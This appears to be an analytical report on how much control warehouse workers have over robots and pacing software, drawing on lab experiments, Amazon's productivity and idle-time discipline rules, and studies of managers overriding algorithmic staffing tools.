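The demand-control model does not separate control over pace from variety in the work. Karasek's idea of control covers the chance to use a range of skills as well as the authority to make decisions, so a varied job can score well on control even if a machine times every step. The Burtch study of robotic warehouses has a similar limit because, according to Gutelius and Pinto, it attributes the extra sprains and strains in busy periods to both a faster pace and less variety.

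### Changing who leads while keeping the output fixed

Van Dijk's team tried to separate control from speed in the laboratory. One at a time, twenty people sat with a two-armed robot and filled boards with coloured tiles. Each board had six slots for the person and six for the robot, and opposite tiles had to match. A new board started every 90 seconds, so the required output was the same throughout. Before placing a tile, the person had to count the T-shaped marks on its back, which made their task slower than the robot's.

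Everyone completed ten boards under each of three arrangements. In the first, the person filled the slots in any order and the robot matched each tile. In the second, the robot chose the slot and colour, and worked one tile ahead so that the person never had to wait. The third was a slow version of the second, in which the robot did not start its next tile until the person had placed theirs. The robot's arms moved at the same speed in all three, and only the timing of when they started differed.

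| Arrangement | Seconds between a person's tiles | Reported workload, compared with the fast robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person leads | 6.8 | Lower on all five scales |
| Fast robot leads | 7.5 | (baseline) |
| Slow robot leads | 8.5 | Lower mental demand and time pressure |

The five scales cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. People worked fastest when they led, but they found the work less demanding than when they followed the fast robot, which suggests that speed is not the only source of strain. Slowing the robot also helped, but on fewer scales.

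The result is less certain because there were only 20 participants and the team treated any p-value below 0.05 as significant on each scale. A strict correction for ten comparisons would require a value below 0.005, and only the drop in mental demand when people led clearly meets that threshold. People also rated the physical demand as lower when they led, although it had not changed, which suggests that a general feeling about the task affected all their answers.

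People who led also had less to watch. The boards for this arrangement had the colours marked in the slots, so a person who led could ignore the robot entirely, but followers had to keep watching where it put each tile. Some of the benefit of leading may have come from this difference. The same is probably true of many real jobs, where someone who follows a machine has to keep checking it to see what to do next.

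The task also left plenty of slack. Six tiles at 7.5 seconds each take 45 seconds, half the time allowed, and the other half went on changing the board and waiting. The stowing targets in Amazon's audit software leave only about ten spare minutes in each hour. Choosing when to start matters much less to someone who has to start immediately to keep up.

The editorial *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction* concludes from the experiment that a lower workload reduces mistakes and so improves safety. That may be true, but the experiment did not test it, because a tile fitted into its slot only if the participant had counted correctly.

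### Leading or following a robot through the aisles

Other experiments come closer to warehouse work. In many warehouses, pickers still walk the aisles with a robot that carries the goods, and either the picker or the robot can lead. Pasparakis, de Vries and de Koster compared the two arrangements in an experiment first reported in 2021 and published in a journal as *In control or under control* (2026). According to a summary by Hosseini and colleagues, people who led the robot were 8.3% more productive on average, while people who followed it made 0.66 fewer errors every 20 minutes.

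Which arrangement is better for the company depends on the cost of an error. In 20 minutes, a picker who leads does the work that a follower would do in about 21 minutes and 40 seconds. Leading saves those 100 seconds but adds two-thirds of an error on average, so it is better for the company if an error costs less than about two and a half minutes of a picker's time. An error caught at the next station might cost less than that, but sending a customer the wrong item will almost certainly cost more.

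The gain in speed has had more publicity than the loss of accuracy. MHL News' *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (2024) quotes a Harvard Business Review article that gives the 8.3% figure, but the quoted passage leaves out the errors. The article explains the gain by self-determination theory, which holds that people are more motivated when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others.

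Hosseini's team repeated the comparison with many more people and also varied the amount of work. They recruited 352 students, with an average age of 18, from a Dutch vocational school for logistics and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. The students walked a fixed route through four aisles with a robot, half in front of it and half behind it, and picked either 77 or 231 products.

| Who leads | Products to pick | Boredom (1 to 5) | Correct picks | Items missed out |
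|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 77 | 1.88 | 93.1% | 1.6% |
| Person | 231 | 1.89 | 92.5% | 1.2% |
| Robot | 77 | 2.55 | 91.5% | 3.5% |
| Robot | 231 | 2.17 | 81.3% | 11.9% |

Tripling the work made almost no difference to the accuracy of people who led. For people who followed, it cut the share of correct picks by ten percentage points, mostly because they skipped items. The buffer version of Karasek's model predicts this pattern, though for strain rather than accuracy. However, the people who followed were less bored when they had more to do, so a heavy workload partly made up for the lack of control. A manager who judged the arrangement by how engaged people seemed might therefore not notice the extra errors.

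The accuracy result contradicts that of Pasparakis and colleagues, and the equipment may partly explain why. People who led had a phone strapped to one arm that showed the current order and the next one. People who followed read their orders from a tablet on the back of the robot, and had to wait for it to stop before they could start looking for the product. They had several items to collect at each stop and could easily have forgotten one on the way to the shelf. Giving followers the same phone would show how much of the difference comes from the information people had rather than from who led.

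In all four groups, the robot drove at the same speed and moved on only when the participant confirmed a pick, so it did not really set the pace either. Leaders believed that the robot was responding to them, but the researchers had programmed its route in advance. The experiment therefore changed who seemed to be in charge and what people could see, but left actual control over timing much the same. If the impression of control alone can have such an effect, a worker's sense of being driven matters in its own right, and a company could improve that impression without giving workers any real control.

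Followers with the heavier workload almost certainly made more correct picks a minute. Applied to the totals, the percentages give about 188 correct picks and 43 wrong ones for followers with 231 products, and about 70 correct picks for followers with 77. All the rounds took roughly 9 to 13 minutes. A company that counted only correct picks would therefore choose the arrangement with the most mistakes.

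A trial in a working warehouse shows that it is practical for pickers to lead a vehicle. *Together, we travel* (Klumpp, 2023) reports that picking time fell by up to about a third when a retailer piloted a truck that drives itself behind the picker. But the pilot did not include a truck that led the picker, so the saving may come entirely from not having to drive rather than from leading.

Pickers can also switch between robots as they go, instead of each working with one robot. *Picking the best bot* (Ghorashi Khalilabadi, Roy and de Koster, 2025) studied this "swarm" policy using a mathematical model and simulation. The policy raised productivity under many realistic conditions, according to INFORMS's *Finding the Best Ways for Humans and Robots to Work Together* (2026). Simulated pickers do not get tired or bored, so this is evidence about the flow of goods, not about what people would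 like. It does suggest that a company could tie people less closely to one machine without losing output.

### When people prefer the machine to decide

Some experiments favour giving the machine more authority. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) studied who should allocate tasks in a team of people and robots in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*. In the conference version, the robot allocated tasks better than the workers did, and people preferred to work with a highly autonomous robot. Gombolay and colleagues had expected workers to do best with partial authority over the allocation.

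Van Dijk's team, whose results point the other way, suggest that people will give up some autonomy if they get enough help in return. In Gombolay's experiments and a similar one on building a bridge with a robot, the robot's initiative brought clear benefits, such as finishing sooner or having to reschedule less. The robot's lead in the tile task did not benefit the person.

The experiments also concern different decisions. Computers are good at dividing a list of jobs among a team, and few people enjoy doing it under time pressure. Choosing when to reach for the next item takes no calculation, and the picker knows best whether their arm needs a rest. A picker could reasonably want software to plan the day and still want to start each pick when they are ready.

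It also matters who gains from the better plan. A team in an experiment can stop when it finishes early, but if a warehouse team fills its orders faster, the company can give it more orders or raise the expected rate. People who are glad to hand over the schedule in a laboratory might feel differently if a more efficient schedule led to a higher target.

People also differ in whether they prefer to lead or follow. *Human Leading or Following Preferences* (2024) describes a robot that tracks its partner's preference and how well they are performing, and gradually adjusts who selects and schedules the tasks. Hosseini and colleagues recommend that future experiments account for personal traits such as regulatory focus, which is roughly whether someone concentrates on achieving gains or on avoiding mistakes. A group average can hide that an arrangement suits half of the members and irritates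 the rest.

Slower machines are not always welcome either. In the assembly task used in *Socially interactive industrial robots*, the robot takes about 50 seconds to do its part at the highest speed that EU safety rules allow, and the worker takes about half as long. The worker is supposed to complete as many assemblies as possible but has to wait about 25 seconds in every cycle, which the researchers thought could lead to boredom and frustration. They also built a version in which the robot finishes first, because that could cause stress. A wait is more likely to feel like a rest if the worker has no target to meet and can sit down or look away.

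### From ten minutes to a ten-hour shift

These experiments were very short. Hosseini's participants worked for no more than about 13 minutes, or 2.4% of a shift with nine working hours. Van Dijk's spent about 15 minutes on each arrangement. That is long enough to affect mood and attention but far too short for a musculoskeletal disorder to develop. Also, nobody in either experiment could lose their job for being slow.

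The short duration could make control look either more or less important than it is. Working with a robot was new to 93% of the students in Hosseini's study, and they may enjoy leading one less after a week. But the freedom to pause matters little to someone who is fresh, and should matter much more in the ninth hour, when the same reach hurts and a few seconds of rest would help. The surveys cover people who work those hours, and those who had trouble taking breaks were injured more often, but they were not randomly assigned to jobs with or without breaks.

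The results probably carry over to attention and mistakes, since these can change within minutes and would be expected to get worse over a long shift. They are much weaker evidence about injuries. A picker who controls the timing but still makes 4,000 picks a day puts nearly the same total load on the shoulder, and may feel better about the work until the shoulder is injured. More control can make the work less stressful, and better breaks may give tired muscles time to recover, but neither has been shown to make a high rate safe.

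## Can workers see, question or stop the system that paces them?

Amazon's warehouse workers can usually find out how fast they are working, but they have little say over what happens as a result. They can explain why they stopped scanning, and a manager decides which minutes to excuse. They can pause or stop a conveyor belt, but the lost time may count against them. Most of what outsiders know comes from internal documents and workers who spoke out, and Amazon has changed its rules several times since 2019.

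### From the scanner to a warning

Amazon can discipline a worker for being slow or for being idle, and it handles the two separately.

Discipline for slow work starts with a target. In a November 2020 letter to members of Congress, Amazon (2020) said it set targets at its warehouse in Fall River, Massachusetts, at the speed 75% of workers were already reaching, and typically updated them at least once a quarter. Workers faced corrective action only if they missed the target and were among the slowest 3% to 5%. Before the pandemic, new employees with 160 hours or less in the job were exempt. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describes the same 75% rule in Canada, where workers in the bottom 5% could get written warnings. After the third and final warning, the process could "progress to termination".

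Amazon and one of its lawyers have described managers' role in warning and firing workers differently. Lecher (2019), in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*, quotes a 2018 letter in which the lawyer wrote that the system generates warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". The lawyer added that Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at one site in about a year for missing productivity quotas. Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that software alone fired workers, according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that managers could stop a warning if a worker's explanation satisfied them. These accounts could both be accurate if the system sends warnings by default and managers can stop them but don't have to approve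 them.

The most detailed public rules on idle time are in Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023). The Staten Island warehouse used them in 2019, according to Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon’s Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022). Software added up every gap of at least five minutes in a worker's activity. Each shift, managers looked for the "top offender", asked that person for an explanation and deducted time for any "true barriers", such as errors in labour tracking. The remaining minutes determined the penalty.

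| Unexcused time off task in one day | No warning in the past 12 months | Already on a first warning | Already on a final warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60 to 119 minutes | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 2 hours or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

If a final warning or dismissal was likely, the manager had to bring in human resources and take a written statement from the worker. People therefore took part in these decisions, but according to The New York Times' *The Amazon That Customers Don’t See* (2021), the system treated idle workers as at fault unless a manager entered an excuse by hand. One manager could be tracking up to 100 people.

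Managers concentrated on one person per shift, so many others who passed 30 minutes probably heard nothing. Workers did not know this. According to the guidelines, the aim is making sure staff know about the auditing rather than "writing everyone up".

Amazon paused speed-related write-ups from March to October 2020. Managers were supposed to tell each worker in person, but many at Staten Island learned of the pause only in midsummer. If workers at other warehouses also found out late, reduced fear of write-ups explains less of that spring's fall in injuries than Amazon's Soteria team thought.

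The pause may also not have covered idle time, which the Staten Island guidelines classed as a behavioural offence. The Senate HELP Committee reports that managers issued more behavioural, attendance and safety write-ups while speed-related ones were paused. At Fall River, Amazon had fired 25 people for time off task and two for missing targets by 21 October 2020, out of about 3,800 employed there that year.

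In June 2021 Amazon relaxed the idle-time rule. Clark told US staff in *Update on our vision to be Earth’s Best Employer* that the company would now average time off task over a longer period. Amazon also told The New York Times that it would no longer fire anyone for one bad day, and that people it had fired for one could reapply.

Workers could still get a warning for one bad day. On 22 December 2023, a worker had 48 minutes of "unknown idle time", which the worker put down to several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes and issued a first written warning for the other 34. This was the same penalty as under Amazon's 2019 rule, for about the same number of minutes, even though the 2024 definition of time off task has a one-hour threshold and sounds much more lenient. The minutes were counted as idle time instead of time off task.

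Amazon told The New York Times that dismissals for either reason made up less than 1% of terminations in 2019. About 650,000 people left the company that year, so if "terminations" includes everyone who left, 1% would still be 6,500 people.

### Finding out the target

Many workers can see their own speed in detail. Throughout his shift, one stower's screen showed his expected rate, actual rate, takt time and total items. Some sites have kiosks where workers can look up their figures for the week and, on Thursdays, their ranking against colleagues. Other workers told the Senate HELP Committee in 2023 that they heard about a low rate only days or weeks later. Amazon says employees in its fulfilment centres can see their own performance at any time.

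Idle time has been harder for workers to check. Those at Staten Island could not easily see their totals, and some wrote down their whole day in a notebook in case a manager asked. In 2020 Amazon told Congress that managers at Fall River notified workers when their unscheduled time passed 30 minutes and was unusually high compared with their peers'. Under the Staten Island rules, 30 minutes was enough for a first warning, so a worker who relied on such a notice would have found out too late to avoid one.

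Workers may also know their target without knowing how it is set. Amazon explained its 75% rule to Congress, but a British worker interviewed by Fairwork (2024) did not really know how Amazon calculated the rate. A Canadian worker told PressProgress that his trainer suggested aiming for 300 picks an hour, then 350, and said the rate was 400. He later heard it was 450.

The same worker said that often only one or two people reached the target, which cannot be true if 75% of workers already meet it. He may have been exaggerating, or managers may announce a higher number than the one Amazon uses for discipline. In the second case, workers could see a rate on the whiteboard every morning and still not know how slow they would have to be to get a warning.

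Workers have sometimes persuaded Amazon to lower a target. In 2019, packers at Fall River told the general manager that theirs was too high for the size of the products they handled. Amazon collected data, found they were right and adjusted the target. That year it also exempted some stowers from productivity feedback because full bins were slowing them down. Both complaints concerned something Amazon could measure. A worker whose shoulder hurts at the normal rate would find it harder to make a case this way, since most colleagues are meeting the target.

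### Correcting the record

Vice obtained a template that shows how a manager might go through a worker's idle time. It covers one evening in March 2019.

| Minutes | The worker's explanation | Excused? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Went to floor one and was sent to floor two | No |
| 5 | Equipment fault, which a lead worker confirmed | Yes |
| 10 | Toilet | Yes |
| 10 | Talking to a colleague | No |
| 11 | Could not remember | No |

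Vice gives the total as 47 minutes, though the listed periods add up to 51. Either way, more than 30 minutes remain after the deductions, which was enough for a first warning. Without the 15 minutes spent going to the wrong floor, the remaining time would have been too short for one. The template does not show whether the worker misread an instruction or followed a bad one.

The machine fault did not count against this worker because someone else could confirm it. A worker with no witness has to rely on the manager's trust or on video. Amazon used camera footage to check what people said, and in one case the footage disproved a worker's account. Footage could also help a worker, but only if a manager looks for it.

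Dayana Santos lost her job at Staten Island in a similar way. According to The New York Times, her bus was late, so managers moved her from her usual work to picking. They offered her another assignment after lunch, but she never received it, and by then someone else had taken her picking station. She walked around the building looking for a free one while her time off task kept rising, and Amazon fired her that afternoon. Amazon contested her unemployment benefits, but a judge ruled in her favour, noting that she had no earlier warnings and that the company had not shown she was off task.

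The judge expected Amazon to prove its case, but inside the warehouse workers had to account for each gap themselves. Vice describes another worker at the site who could justify only 1 hour and 12 minutes of 3 hours and 57 minutes of recorded inactivity. Amazon fired this worker over the remaining 2 hours and 45 minutes. That is a long time to leave unexplained, and some of these dismissals were surely fair. But for shorter gaps, "does not remember" is an honest answer from someone who has scanned thousands of items that day.

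Memory gets worse with time. The Staten Island guidelines required the conversation and any warning to take place by the end of the worker's next shift. The Senate HELP Committee found two cases at Amazon in which the worker heard about the discipline more than ten days later.

Managers also differ in what they excuse. Amazon told Congress in 2020 that managers take toilet breaks into account before disciplining anyone. The Staten Island template excuses the whole ten minutes, but the manager in the December 2023 case excused only the walk there and back. If that manager had excused more time, the worker would have received no warning.

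Under the 2019 rules at Staten Island, workers could appeal certain disciplinary decisions either to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of hourly workers. Such a panel is a real check on managers because its members know what the job is like and how often the equipment breaks. How often panels overturn warnings would show how much the right to appeal helps workers.

Temporary agency staff and anyone in their first 90 days could not appeal. A full-time worker reaches 160 hours in four weeks, so if the two rules applied together, new employees spent about two months subject to discipline for slow work without being able to appeal. Many left before gaining that right. Amazon was losing about 3% of its hourly workers a week before the pandemic, and at that rate about a third of new recruits would leave within 90 days. The true share was probably higher, because many recruits lasted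 only days or weeks.

### Pausing without a penalty

Amazon told Congress in 2020 that it trains workers to slow down if they cannot work safely and well at their current speed. It also encourages everyone to take cool-down breaks in hot weather whenever they need them. But workers told the Senate HELP Committee that their targets stayed the same in extreme heat, so someone who takes a break may have to work faster afterwards.

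Brown (2021), an Amazon worker, told a Senate committee that even pausing to wipe sweat from one's forehead could lead to a write-up. A write-up under the idle-time rule seems unlikely for so short a pause, because the rule ignored gaps shorter than five minutes. But short pauses do lower a worker's rate and raise the average takt time.

How long a worker needs to make up for a longer pause depends on how much faster than the required pace he normally works. The worker who had to average 13 seconds between scans, pauses included, would gain one second on each item if he normally took 12. He would then need to scan 600 items, or work for two hours, to make up for a ten-minute trip to the toilet. If he normally took 13 seconds, he could make up the time only by speeding up.

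Safe methods have the same problem. Amazon tells workers to use a step stool for high shelves, but one worker said, "You can't run and get [a stool] every time", because the trip counts as time off task. If a worker needs the stool for one item in five and using it takes ten extra seconds, the average time per item rises by two seconds, a sixth of a 12-second target.

Amazon also requires two people to lift anything between 50 and 100 pounds. The second person has to leave their own station, and several workers said colleagues were often unavailable. One worker asked for help with a 90-pound item stuck in a conveyor belt, but was refused and told to hurry up because she was behind on her quota. She lifted it alone and ended up with three bulging discs and four dislocated ribs.

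Workers may not use a right to pause, even if nobody forbids it, because they lose time immediately and the software records it under their name, while any one lift probably would not have injured them anyway. Skipping the stool once is a small risk, but a worker who skips it every time to protect their average takes that risk hundreds of times a week.

Amazon may not gain much from this pressure. Paul Stroup, who led corporate teams studying its warehouse workers, told The New York Times that in experiments, prodding people did not raise their productivity enough to be worth the anxiety. Work on the issue stalled when the pandemic began.

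### Stopping the machines

Conveyor belts at Amazon have stop buttons, which workers can press in a dangerous situation or when they cannot keep up. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee that managers often reprimanded people for using them. At one site, managers would shout, "Who stopped it! Turn it back on!" Another worker said that a woman passed out with her head next to a moving belt, and that the manager tried to keep boxes away from her head but did not stop the line.

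At some sites, belts also stop automatically when overloaded, and a blue light comes on. This should be more reliable than a button because no worker has to take responsibility for the stop, but people still decide how quickly to restart. One worker was hit in the back by a box that a colleague threw while managers were rushing everyone to clear the blue light.

Packages fall off overloaded belts that keep running. One worker trying to get around fallen boxes caught his foot under a belt, tripped, and eventually needed an amputation. Amazon objects that the committee's stories are unverified anecdotes, and the stories cannot show how often managers refuse to stop a belt. But an Amazon email supports the part about falling boxes. It announced a new way of diverting packages and quoted a worker who was glad about "not having packages all over the floor".

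Taking broken equipment out of use can be difficult too. At a warehouse in Deltona, Florida, workers were supposed to put red tags on damaged carts to send them for repair. According to labour judge Rosas (2025) in *Amazon.com Services LLC*, a worker, Anthony Mundorff, saw colleagues remove the tags and put the carts back into use, and Amazon did not dispute this. Those colleagues may just have needed a cart. If workers have too few carts and a rate to meet, they have a reason to undo each other's safety decisions even when no manager tells them to.

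Mundorff did not report the removed tags to managers at the time. In August 2022, when he could find no red tags, he used erasable marker to write "red tag", the defects, "OSHA" and the names of two unions on five carts. Amazon gave him a final written warning for writing on the carts. Lawyers for the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise, alleged that the real reason was his activism. Amazon denied this and filed objections to the judge's decision in February 2025. The NLRB's *Amazon.com Services LLC* lists the case as open.

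A few employees supervise the robots instead of working at their pace. The amnesty floor monitors at Kent, who restart stalled robots and clear fallen items from the robot floor, control when at least some machines move again. Pickers and stowers elsewhere may be waiting for the monitors to finish, which probably puts them under pressure to hurry, much like workers beside a stopped conveyor belt. The monitors' safety depends on whether nearby robots stay still or keep their distance until the floor is clear, and on whether monitors can take as long as they need without a penalty.

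### Reporting a problem

Amazon points to several ways for workers to raise concerns. They can use an anonymous ethics line, and every building has a board where they can post questions and read managers' answers. They can also report hazards and near misses through a program called Dragonfly, on a phone or at a terminal. Amazon says it acted on more than 200,000 pieces of Dragonfly feedback in 2023, but that total does not separate reports of blocked aisles from complaints about the pace of work, and the two need very different responses.

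Amazon's answers about Fall River suggest that its safety channels there rarely dealt with pace. Workers answered safety questions when they logged in each day, but none of the questions was specifically about whether their rate affected their safety. The warehouse's Safety Review Board draws up plans to reduce injuries, but it had never recommended or considered including lower targets in them. Amazon said this had not been necessary because it already adjusted targets in other ways. The packers who did get a lower target had gone to the general manager.

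The online feedback board, MyVoice, lets workers post anonymously, but they can normally see posts only from their own site. Its terms of use forbid sharing comments with anyone without access. This rule makes it harder for workers to show a regulator or a union that many colleagues have made the same complaint about the rate. An Amazon manager testified that the rule protects employees' names and photos as well as company information. The National Labor Relations Board's lawyers challenged it in the Mundorff case.

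## What happens when people overrule software that allocates the work?

Managers can improve on staffing software when they have information it lacks, but they can also override it to keep more people than they need. In 2026, Amazon warehouse managers repeatedly rejected software recommendations to move workers between areas, and the company began planning stricter enforcement. Outsiders can't tell whether the managers or the software were usually right. Amazon may not know either, because an override prevents the move that would have tested the recommendation.

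### Rechecking the staffing every three minutes

Amazon calls the software Full Facility Load Balancing. It uses package volumes to estimate where a building has too many or too few workers, rechecks staffing about every three minutes, and flags workers who could move to a busier area. These details come from internal documents seen by Business Insider, according to *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), an article in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks.

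The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the $193 million is probably just the cost of those hours. At 2,000 hours a year each, 7 million hours is the work of 3,500 full-time people, or about 0.3% of Amazon's 1.1 million frontline employees. The share would be higher if the projection covers only some of Amazon's buildings.

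Amazon says both figures are inaccurate and come from hypothetical models, not real productivity. It also says that managers stay in charge and that the tool only gives them information faster. If Amazon is right about the figures, they are weak evidence that the software works and a weak reason to make managers obey it.

A model that leaves out the time it takes workers to switch areas can easily overstate this kind of saving. Suppose a worker needs five minutes to walk to another area and log in, and another five to return. A 15-minute lull yields only five minutes of work elsewhere, and a lull of less than ten minutes yields none. Software that rechecks every three minutes will detect many lulls that are too short to use.

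Greenawalt reported that Amazon also planned to pilot Project Eluna, its AI adviser for managers, at a fulfilment centre in Tennessee over the 2025 holiday season, starting with parcel sorting. A manager can ask Eluna where to move people to avoid a bottleneck. Managers may take advice they have asked for more readily than advice that arrives every few minutes.

### Why managers resisted

By July 2026, managers had overridden, disabled or bypassed the load-balancing tool and a related system called DOPLERS, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). The managers said the software missed what was happening on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns.

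Fadilpasic (2026), in *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, adds that managers especially distrusted recommendations that might leave their own area short of people. Some said the system did not understand urgency and took workers away from areas that needed more. Managers found "loopholes" for adding staff hours and asked their superiors to shut off the staffing controls.

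Amazon concluded that recommendations alone would not change what managers did, and that the software could not deliver its expected benefits if people ignored it. The company therefore planned guardrails that the system would enforce. In its roadmaps, Amazon set "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026 and aimed for fewer manual staffing interventions.

These plans are hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement a month earlier that managers stay in charge. The statement may have been true at the time, but managers who cannot refuse a move are not really in charge of staffing. Whether they keep control depends largely on the form the guardrails take. Managers would still make the decision if they only had to explain an override, but not if extra staff hours were locked.

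Fewer interventions would also be poor evidence of success, because the number would fall if the recommendations got better, if managers gave up, or if Amazon made the override harder to reach.

Amazon has a reasonable complaint about the overrides. According to Fadilpasic, they seemed to keep the software from working properly. This is plausible because the staff moves depend on each other. If packing is due to receive three people from stowing and the stowing manager refuses, packing stays short-staffed. Three minutes later the software may try to take three people from picking instead. The picking manager then sees an unreasonable request and has a new reason to distrust the system.

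### Local knowledge or spare staff?

A manager deciding whether to release a worker has to weigh two possible losses. Let p be the chance that the area will need the worker after all, S the output it would lose by being short, and V the output the worker could add elsewhere. Keeping the worker is better for the building if:

p × S > (1 − p) × V

Suppose being one worker short would delay 60 orders, and that worker could complete 20 orders elsewhere. With a 10% chance of needing the worker, keeping them prevents 6 delayed orders on average but means 18 fewer are completed elsewhere, so the manager should let the worker move. A manager whose results depend only on their own area, however, gains nothing from those 18 orders, so keeping the worker looks sensible whenever there is any chance of needing them.

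The software may also be wrong about p, the chance of needing the worker. If the manager knows that a late truck is about to arrive, that chance might be 60%. Keeping the worker would then save 36 orders and lose 8. The override looks the same in both cases, and a manager may well have both motives at once.

Retail managers' overrides seem to help in some cases and hurt in others. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarises research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding a model when it had little historical data or conditions were very uncertain, but could make matters worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. Kwon (2024), in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, examines how store managers can raise productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand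 and schedules staff.

An office experiment offers some evidence on what managers know about their staff. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied 95 analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency who handled 1,405 cases against firms. Managers assigned cases to 39 analysts, chosen at random, and an algorithm assigned cases to the other 56. The algorithm evened out workloads and gave priority to cases close to a legal deadline.

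Analysts who got their cases from managers finished 40.4% of them by the end of 2023. Getting cases from the algorithm instead lowered that share by about 5 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between cases and analysts. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to almost no change, and a second test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the result is suggestive at best. Fines and appeals did not differ between the two groups, which is some evidence that the faster group's work was not sloppier.

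Ferreira and Cermeño León think the managers did better because they matched complex cases to experienced analysts. The managers also knew things that the agency's data left out, such as who wrote well and who was reliable under time pressure. But the algorithm was at a disadvantage in the comparison. The agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when the algorithm drew up the lists, so it could not have matched work to them. The managers also had fewer people to allocate than usual, so they could give each one more thought.

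The same experiment tested a milder kind of automation, in which analysts were shown a suggested completion date. This raised on-time completion by about 4 percentage points, mostly for cases that managers had assigned. The result favours using software to advise people rather than replace them, though the experiment did not test an algorithm that managers could overrule. Warehouse managers also have much less time to decide than people allocating legal cases, and may know their workers less well.

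### Packers who choose a bigger box

Workers overrule software too. In the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, packers get instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and the order in which to pack the items. They departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by using a bigger box.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, distinguish two reasons why packers depart from an algorithm's instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer knows more than the algorithm and has a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the packer cannot or does not want to follow the instruction exactly. For example, items that fit in a box according to the algorithm may take several attempts to pack by hand.

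Sun and colleagues changed the algorithm rather than trying to make packers comply with it. They used machine learning to predict which packages would lead a worker to switch to a larger box, and changed the algorithm's instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in August and September 2018, according to a summary by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022).

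Workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of the packages that the new algorithm targeted, down from 29.5%. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the method could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

The time saved is surprisingly large for such a small change in behaviour. If all of it came from the 5.7% of packages where workers no longer switched boxes, each avoided switch would have saved about 79% of the normal packing time (4.5 ÷ 5.7). That is possible if workers try the small box, give up and start again. But the new instructions probably also helped with packages that workers would previously have squeezed into the assigned box.

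Amazon could use its managers' overrides in a similar way. If managers always refuse to release people in the half hour before trucks leave, the software could learn to stop issuing those requests at that time. But it could also learn to accommodate managers who hoard workers. Alibaba could see directly that switching boxes took longer, whereas Amazon would first need to find out which refusals were mistakes.

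### The same records, two explanations

Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations. Managers reject 40 and accept 60, each of which saves 10 minutes of labour. The table shows two invented warehouses where this happens.

| | Managers know more than the software | Managers hoard staff |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 60 accepted moves | Saves 10 minutes | Saves 10 minutes |
| Each of the 40 rejected moves, if it had gone ahead | Would lose 20 minutes | Would save 10 minutes |
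| Total with overrides | 600 minutes saved | 600 minutes saved |
| Total if the company enforces every move | 200 minutes lost | 1,000 minutes saved |

The company's records would be identical in the two warehouses, because nobody observes what a rejected move would have done. An analyst who assumed that rejected moves were as good as accepted ones would predict that enforcement would save 1,000 minutes in both, but in the first warehouse it would turn a saving into a loss.

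*Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, analyses this kind of problem. In their study, a person supervises a machine that makes repeated high-stakes decisions, such as whether a patient needs a biopsy. If the doctor overrules a recommendation for a biopsy, there is no tissue sample to show whether the doctor was right. According to ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, the research shows that the setting itself can keep a supervisor from learning whether the machine is better, though people often attribute overrides to a dislike of algorithms. Amazon's managers could therefore keep distrusting good software, or trusting bad software, without being stubborn or careless.

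### Testing the software while managers can still refuse

Amazon could start by logging a reason for each override. A manager might record that a truck is due, that a machine has failed, that the worker isn't trained for the other job, or that they want to keep someone spare. Some of these reasons are easy to check afterwards. If managers say a truck is due 50 times and one arrives 45 times, they probably have useful information that the software should have had too.

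Logs have limits, though, because managers will learn which reasons attract no questions, and nobody can write a thoughtful explanation every three minutes. A truthful reason may also be a bad one. For example, a manager might add workers to unload a truck that does arrive on time, even though the area already had enough people. Logs show why managers overrode the software, but a trial is needed to find out whether they were right.

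In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024) describe an experiment in which people make the final decision. The researchers randomise whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation in each case, which lets them compare people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. They applied the method to a risk assessment used before criminal trials.

A warehouse would have to randomise whole shifts instead of single recommendations, because moving one worker changes the staffing of two areas and affects what the software recommends next. On some shifts managers would see the recommendations, and on others the software would only record them. Comparing these shifts would show whether managers do better with the tool.

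To learn about the rejected moves, the company could vary what happens if a manager does nothing. On ordinary shifts, a move would happen only if the manager accepted it. On the other shifts, it would go ahead unless the manager cancelled it, which should take a single tap. Managers could refuse any move on either kind of shift, but would probably allow more on the second.

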